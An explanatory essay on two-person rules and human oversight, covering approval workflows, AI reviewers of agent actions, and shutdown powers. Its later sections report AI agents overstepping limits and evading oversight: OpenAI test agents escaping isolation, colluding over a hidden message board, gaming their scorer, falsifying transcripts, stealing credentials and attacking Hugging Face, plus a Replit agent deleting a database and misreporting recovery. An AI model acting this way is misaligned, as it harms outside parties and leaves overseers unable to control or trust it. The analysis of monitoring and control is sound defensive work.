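The two checkers' errors are probably not independent. Both people know that the software has proposed a match, and in a 2020 experiment by John Howard and colleagues, people were more inclined to judge two faces the same when told that someone else or an algorithm had already done so. The software's false matches will also mostly be lookalikes, the faces most likely to fool both checkers. If the software compares a visitor with 10,000 photographs and wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, about one innocent visitor in ten will match somebody.

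A person working with an algorithm might do better than two people. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to forensic face examiners, other groups and four algorithms. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging the ratings of two examiners. But the examiners had up to three months and their own equipment, unlike a stadium guard, and the researchers combined the ratings mathematically after each party had judged alone. People who see an algorithm's answer first may use it less well. In experiments by Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock, people made better decisions with the help of a highly accurate simulated face-recognition system, but still did worse than the system alone.

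Phillips and colleagues' result also doesn't show that the algorithm could replace one of the two people under Article 14(5). Those people are checking an alert that the algorithm raised, so counting its output again would add nothing. A second algorithm from another company might add something, provided it didn't wrongly match the same lookalikes.

Regulators have no agreed way to test whether the people who confirm matches do so accurately. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone catches errors. An empirical test, in which staff monitor the system and researchers count how many faulty outputs the staff detect, can measure this, but it takes time and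 expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Article 14(5) is easier to test than most oversight rules because a face match is either right or wrong. An auditor could insert 50 known lookalikes into a month's alerts and count how many both checkers confirmed.

Without such a test, an organisation may wrongly assume that requiring two people to click "approve" provides protection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

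### How a system collects approvals

Computing companies use multi-party approval for operations such as deleting backups, changing who has access to a system, or copying an AI model. An administrator lists the protected operations, names the people who may approve each one, and sets how many must agree and how long they have. When somebody requests a protected operation, the system holds the request and notifies the approvers. Each approver signs in with their own account and accepts or refuses. If enough accept in time, the system carries out the operation, and otherwise the request expires.

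*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how to build human review into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The workflow creates a token to identify the request, then pauses. A separate application shows the reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences. When they decide, the application returns the token with their answer, and the workflow continues or ends.

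If nobody answers, the request goes to other reviewers or to management, or the system applies a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the operation. The record should include who reviewed the request, when they were notified, when they answered and what they decided. The two times can show whether a reviewer answered too quickly to have read the request.

AWS would let agents read data without approval and require one reviewer for low-risk changes. It would require stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS also allows reviewers to approve a type of action once and let the agent repeat it. It advises limiting this permission to a specific command, type of input or resource, and warns that a blanket permission removes human oversight from a whole class of actions.

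To be effective, a second approval must also apply only to the exact action the reviewers saw. Otherwise, an agent could get consent to delete one folder and then delete another. Reviewers also need to see what the command will really do, as the Bybit theft showed. Changing the approval rule must itself require several approvals, or an administrator could act alone by adding a second account of his own to the list of approvers or lowering the threshold to one.

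### Who may copy a model

For many AI developers, the most valuable file is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building.

RAND recommended keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Both steps make multi-party approval more effective. If a developer requires two approvals to open its main store but an engineer keeps another copy on a test server, a thief can take that copy without any approval. A requester who can choose among many approvers is also more likely to find two who agree, as the earlier calculation for ten managers showed.

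Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called in 2023 for two-party control over all systems used to develop, host and deploy the most advanced models. In May 2025 it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security measures for its most capable model at the time. OpenAI reported in 2024 that access to storage containing its weights required approval from several people, and that permission expired after a set time.

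The companies' own descriptions show that the practice exists, but the companies did not publish how many requests approvers refuse or how often the second approver knows enough to question the first. An approval rate near 100 per cent could mean that staff ask only when they need to, or that nobody reads the requests.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a server can send out only 10 megabits a second. Copying them out would take about nine days, which would give the security team time to notice a theft even if both approvers were deceived.

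No one can approve every use of the weights, because the computers that answer customers' questions read them constantly. An engineer who can change the software on those computers may reach the weights without asking for access. The developer therefore also needs a second person to review changes to that software, much of which AI agents now write.

### When an agent changes a live system

Most software teams have a two-person rule for code. One programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and another reviews it before it becomes part of the product. Teams often apply similar rules to the servers and databases that the product runs on. An AI agent can bypass these rules if it inherits the permissions of an engineer who doesn't need approval.

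The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that this had happened at Amazon. According to employees it quoted, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, fix a problem in a live system in December 2025. The tool deleted and rebuilt the environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. A change like this would normally need a second person's approval, but the tool had an engineer's permissions and no one else had to agree.

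Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than intended because of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon also rejected the newspaper's account of a second outage.

In both accounts of the December incident, one engineer's permissions were enough to take down a live service. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is a two-person rule. The accounts differ on whether the person or the tool was to blame, which matters for Kiro's reputation but doesn't change the safeguard.

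Kiro also has an optional approval step of its own. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes a supervised mode, in which somebody reviews each action before it takes effect, and an autopilot mode without that review. But the reviewer in supervised mode is usually the engineer who gave the tool its task. An engineer who has misunderstood the problem will probably approve a solution based on the same misunderstanding.

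The same question arises with pull requests. If Anna tells an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, the record shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person has been involved. When GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code, released its coding agent in May 2025, it did not let the person who asked the agent for a pull request provide the required approval. Its competitor GitLab lets projects prevent a change's author, and anyone who added code to it, from approving it.

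Such rules work only if the platform can identify who gave the instruction. If an agent runs on Anna's computer and submits code under her name, the platform treats her as the author. But if the agent has its own account, she may look like an independent reviewer unless that account is linked to her request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further by proposing that nobody who benefits from an AI's output should approve it. This would rule out a colleague who needs Anna's change to finish his own project, and might leave a small team with no eligible reviewer.

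A second reviewer can stop deliberately harmful code. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, a maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a software project, rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted. One rejection doesn't show how often review works. Review fails if the maintainer is the attacker. In 2024 a programmer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer and had become a maintainer too.

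### More requests than anyone can read

A second approval takes time, and agents can produce requests faster than people can read them. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to assess, one reviewer spends two and a half hours a day on them, and two reviewers spend five hours between them. Some requests, such as a change to a database, may need longer than 30 seconds to understand.

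Code review is already under similar pressure. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more pull requests than those on other teams, and that review times were 91 per cent longer. These teams may have differed in other ways, and the company profits from concern about the problem. Even so, a team that doubles its output without adding reviewers must either wait longer for reviews or spend half as long reviewing each change.

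Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, one of the few published figures on how people answer an agent's requests. A high approval rate is not enough to establish approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, though many writers take it as a sign of this. Suppose that 98 per cent of requests are harmless, and that a careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of the harmless ones and 5 per cent of the harmful ones. Her overall approval rate is 93.2 per cent, almost the same as that of a reviewer who approves 93 per cent at random without reading any. Yet she stops 95 per cent of the harmful actions, compared with 7 per cent for the random reviewer.

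To distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. With 20 planted errors, the careful reviewer in the example would catch about 19 and the careless one about one. They also suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which takes less effort but is less reliable. In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people who worked after a robot searched for about as long as people working alone but found fewer of the defects the robot had missed. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

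As users gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving each action and more on a veto. In other figures from early 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

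This may be a sensible use of attention, because someone who knows the tool can watch for signs of trouble instead of answering every prompt, but a veto works only while the user is watching. The figures do not show whether these users stopped harmful actions or only redirected an agent that had misunderstood them. Users who distrusted the agent may also have given up before they had 750 sessions.

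Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. In their account, a person who mostly approves a machine's work gets less practice at the task, becomes less able to judge the work, and gets used to saying yes. If the developer then trains the system on those approvals, the system may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept, which makes careful review even rarer.

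This position paper reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence it cites concerns people who used AI for tasks such as writing an essay, not people who approved an agent's actions. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is. The proposed remedies would be sensible even if the loop is weak. They include recording one's own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, reviewing related actions together, taking enforced breaks, and regularly doing the underlying work without AI.

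### Should people approve only what cannot be undone?

A common proposal is to have people review only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface looked irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. It used its own model to classify the actions, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about eight. At ten minutes each, reviewing those eight would take 80 minutes, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000.

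Someone or something first has to identify the eight irreversible actions among the day's 1,000 requests. Suppose an automatic classifier recognises 95 per cent of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. Reviewers would see about 27 requests a day, fewer than eight of them irreversible, and about two irreversible actions would go through without review every five days. That is far fewer requests to review than 1,000, but most would be harmless, which encourages people to stop reading them.

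An AI agent should not classify the risk of its own actions. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. He had told it not to change anything, but nothing enforced that instruction. The agent then told him, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored. AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify actions if it has read the same untrusted material as the request, because an attacker could hide text there that causes the model to label a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules instead, such as requiring approval for every deletion. The rules should also operate outside the agent, at the point where its commands reach other systems.

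The larger problem is that reversible actions can do great harm. Amazon's engineers could rebuild the environment that Kiro deleted, but customers went without the service for 13 hours. If a faulty change costs a company $1,000 a minute, and staff take 30 minutes to notice it and 10 to reverse it, the company loses $40,000. Small actions can also add up, as they did at Knight Capital, where none of the 4 million trades was large enough to ruin the firm on its own.

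Letting agents read data without approval, as AWS would, is reasonable only if every route by which the data could leave is closed or requires approval. Otherwise, an agent that reads a customer's medical records could post them to a public website, and no one could undo the disclosure.

A better test is how much harm an action could do before somebody notices and reverses it. AWS comes close to this by sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while the operator is kept aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS does not specify whether the operator hears about medium-risk actions in time to stop them, so they could be at level six or seven on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

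Engineers can also reduce the number of approvals needed by making more actions reversible. If deleted files can be recovered for seven days, a person has a week to object. If outgoing e-mails wait ten minutes, a supervisor can cancel one that is clearly wrong. Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that it needs permission to reach beyond. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in its internal use of Claude Code by 84 per cent. Reviewers then have fewer requests to read, and refusing one is more likely to matter.

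### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

An AI reviewer does not get bored, so it can read the 300th request as closely as the first. It cannot be one of the two reviewers for remote biometric identification, because Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two natural persons. For other uses, organisations can decide whether an AI's review counts as an approval. When GitHub released an AI tool for reviewing pull requests, the tool could comment on a change, but its comments did not count towards the required approvals.

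Anthropic has published error rates for an AI reviewer that can replace many of the user's approvals in Claude Code. The reviewer examines the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In tests it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic offers the feature as an improvement on running the agent with no checks, but not as a substitute for careful human review of important systems.

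The AI reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This is the same remedy as hiding the first fingerprint examiner's conclusion from the second. Withholding this information prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into an action and makes it harder for hidden instructions on a web page to mislead both of them.

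An AI reviewer may also share an agent's errors because different companies' models often learn from much of the same text. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in the same year that models acting as judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing commands, and newer models may behave differently. But a reviewer built on the same model as the agent should count as much less than an independent check until someone measures how often the two make the same mistakes.

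The order in which the AI and a person review an action matters even more. Suppose the AI misses 17 per cent of harmful actions and a person misses 20 per cent, independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|
| The AI decides alone | 17% |
| The AI blocks what it rejects, and a person must approve the rest | 3.4% |
| The AI approves most actions, and a person decides only those it rejects | 33.6% |

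In the second arrangement, both the AI and the person must approve an action. AWS recommends something similar for high-risk actions, with an automatic filter that removes clear violations before a person sees the request. In the third, the person never sees the 17 per cent of harmful actions that the AI misses, and wrongly releases a fifth of those it catches. Companies may still choose the third arrangement because it saves the most human time and lets a person approve harmless actions that the AI would have blocked. But a manager who hears that "a human reviews every flagged action" could easily mistake it for the second arrangement, which is safer.

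An AI reviewer is most useful against honest mistakes. Against malice, human and AI reviewers have different weaknesses. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding human overseers gives attackers new targets, since people can be bribed, threatened or tricked. An attacker can't bribe a language model, but can try thousands of hidden messages on a copy of it until one works, without making a colleague suspicious.

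The threat may also come from inside the organisation. If one administrator can change the AI reviewer's instructions or switch it off, a rule that requires both his approval and the AI's still lets him act alone. The AI counts as a second party only if he needs another person's consent to change it or switch it off.

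## Who can stop an AI developer's own systems?

AI developers run agents on their own research computers, often with fewer safeguards than the versions they sell to customers. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

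The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what was meant to be a closed environment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated their behaviour with help from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to fool the program that scored them.

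### The warnings before the attack

In its incident report of August 2026, OpenAI sets out what its staff noticed and when. Clock times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unofficial message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
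| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks the test from running |
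| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June the on-call staff, who were the human second party, had an alert, had connected it to a particular test, and could have recommended stopping. They decided that stopping was unnecessary, so a better stop button would have made no difference.

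The restart on 7 July may have been the more harmful decision. OpenAI had closed the security hole it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Requiring a second person's approval for the restart would have helped only if that person knew what the other team had seen in May.

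On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. In that time agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

This chronology comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. However, Wijk and colleagues did not check how quickly anyone acted, because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation.

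### Who can stop work inside the company

In June the test continued because nobody thought the evidence justified stopping it. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that uncertainty is enough to stop an activity. Its monitoring software, which reads the agents' reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

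If the first alert had counted as severe and staff had followed this timetable on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The company made this claim in hindsight and gives no rate of false alarms.

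OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds when paged. This is a sensible default for a test that staff can run again later.

The people who are paged may end the experiment. OpenAI describes no requirement for a second person to approve either stopping or restarting work. It has promised to clarify who decides on pauses, isolation and the return to normal operation. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether people may approve restarts of their own projects.

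More senior bodies mainly control releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, and it can halt a model's release under a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a release check would not have caught it.

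Anthropic has used something closer to a two-person rule. Under the safety policy it adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. As executives of the same company, both had reasons to want the model released, though each may have known things the other didn't. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

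Even so, both companies stopped valuable work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

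These pauses are evidence that developers can stop when they want to. They don't show what happens when managers disagree with the people raising the alarm, because the companies chose to pause and will choose when to resume. OpenAI says it will end its September pause when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, so the company that runs the system also stops it and judges whether it is safe to continue.

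### Evaluators and auditors from outside

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. An evaluator who can examine a system but has no power to halt it must persuade someone else to act. A company could also let evaluators halt its systems, but it can usually withdraw a power it grants voluntarily.

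The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of how such access works. OpenAI planned for the three investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back, for six days in total. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for their experiments. It could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

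The investigators also worked after the event and had no authority over a live test. They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their findings. An evaluator who could halt a training run worth millions of dollars would probably face much stronger pressure.

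The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper access next time, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. Even that would not give investigators the authority to stop a system. The board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but only the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

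In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An auditor may find that a company ignores its own stopping rules, but if the auditor demands a halt and management refuses, the accord gives nobody the legal means to force one.

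### What a government may order

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It may request under Article 93 that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can be fined for refusing, so the request is much like an order.

The United States has no equivalent law, but Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

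Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more direct power on 23 July, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large developers would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". This means one of the following, outside structured testing:

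- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend

The table compares the bill with the European power and with OpenAI's own rule for severe alerts.

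| | OpenAI's internal rule | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A severe alert | The Commission considers a restriction "necessary and appropriate" | The secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred |
| Evidence | Staff must pause unless they can show that the alert is false | No separate standard for a restriction | No stated standard of proof |
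| Time allowed | 30 minutes after the page | No fixed deadline | "As soon as practicable" |
| Enforcement | Company management | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Audits, court action and penalties of up to $20 million a day |
| Appeal | None described | EU courts | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |
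| Restart | Decision rights still to be clarified | No set rule, but the Commission may accept binding commitments | No rule |

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill doesn't give the government access to the company's servers. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order the company to limit access or disable one capability.

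The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. Legally, the decision would be the secretary's alone, like the president's decision to launch nuclear weapons, although a company could challenge it afterwards.

Neither the European power nor the bill clearly covers what happened in July. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The American bill excludes incidents within structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents broke into another company's computers. But the bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and a company does neither with an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, the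 other model in the attack, was on sale, so the bill would fit it better.

The penalty would also work less well against a larger company. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a penalty of $20 million a day would soon ruin it. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same penalty would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the company might pay it while fighting the order.

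Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That looks difficult. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had only the week of 14 September to act before a break lasting until after the midterm elections.

WLRN also describes the Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would therefore cover work that never reaches a customer. Officials could act before the harm occurred, but they would have to predict it, which is harder than establishing that it has happened.

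Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. One objection blocks such a request, so the Senate never voted on the bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

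California has only asked for advice. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order does not create a shutoff or give anyone the power to use one.

### What a stop has to reach

Ending an agent's program may not be enough to stop it, whoever gives the order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. Gulf News explains that this may mean restricting network access and cutting the link between the agents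 and the computers that run their models.

An agent may also have sent instructions that other systems have not yet carried out. If it has scheduled a bank payment for midnight, stopping the agent at 11 p.m. does not cancel the payment. Somebody has to find out which instructions are pending, which are complete and which can still be reversed.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also blocked network access and locked down the model's weights. Hugging Face had to replace credentials the agents had taken.

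Material that agents leave behind can be as dangerous as the agents themselves. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Most of the earlier agents' runs had ended a week before. Stopping all the earlier agents on 13 July would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed the key and code.

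Copies are easy to overlook too. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the model's family was shut down, but six days later they found another version that was getting little traffic. OpenAI owned all the computers in that case, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, the head of a security company, compares a universal AI kill switch to shutting down the whole internet.

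Another approach, recommended by Jim Sherlock, a security researcher quoted in the same article, is to give agents credentials that expire. If credentials last an hour, an agent that the responders overlook will lose its access within an hour. This works only if agents can't issue themselves new credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Testing the stop before an emergency

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. The organisation should give agents no access to its systems until they pass. It should also test them as a team, because OpenAI's agents did together what they could not have done alone.

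The number of agents also matters. Suppose a stop command works on any one agent 99.9 per cent of the time, and failures are independent. An organisation that tests the command on 100 agents separately has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. But if it has to stop 1,200 agents at once, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one keeps running. That agent could then pass a working password to others that had lost theirs.

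The people running the drill should not rely on the agents' own records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its monitors, so the two accounts may refer to different records. Measuring network traffic from outside the agents' environment would remove the need to know which records agents can alter.

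A drill also tests the staff, since it would show whether the person on call at 3 a.m. has permission to stop a week-long training run and how long they would take to do it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier advice that, before deploying an agent, teams should decide who can stop it. According to DIGIT's account of the August guidance, named people or groups should be responsible for what agents do in riskier uses.

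No published results show how often organisations pass such a drill. Agents might also behave differently if they can tell a drill from a real order, as guards might in Bunn's mock attacks. A technical cut-off is easier to test than obedience, because once the network connection is gone, it doesn't matter whether the agent recognised the exercise.

### Three objections to an outside stop

Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, banks and other services that depend on it. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The risk of disruption is a good reason to begin with smaller measures. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a backup or an earlier version of the model. Disruption is a much weaker objection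 to stopping internal research. Stopping OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June would have delayed some results, but no customer would have lost a service.

An official might also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a competitor. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order, but the order stays in force while the company appeals. If the secretary does not answer a petition within five days, the petition counts as denied. A developer earning $50 billion a year from the model could lose nearly $700 million in those five days, even if a court later found that the order had no basis.

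An expiry date would reduce this risk without slowing the first response. In American federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a comparable rule, the secretary could stop a model alone but would need a court's agreement to continue the stop past the expiry date. The bill's lack of a restart rule is a more serious fault than its reliance on one official, because a mistaken order could last indefinitely.

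The third objection is that outsiders know too little to judge. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly the next day, but this deadline would have let it wait until 4 August to report, more than three weeks after the attack ended. A government that relies on such reports will nearly always be too late to order the first stop.

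Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and could replace its own stolen credentials, but it had no control over the computers where the agents were running. A direct line to AI developers' on-call staff might have shortened the attack, if those staff had a duty to investigate and to pause their own agents when they couldn't rule them out as the source. But Hugging Face would have had to suspect an AI developer before using it.

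An outside authority has more time to learn the facts when deciding whether a stopped system should restart. Investigators can read the transcripts and question the staff while the system is off. OpenAI's tests in early July were offline for about two days, which might have been long enough for an outsider to ask whether anyone had seen the agents communicating.
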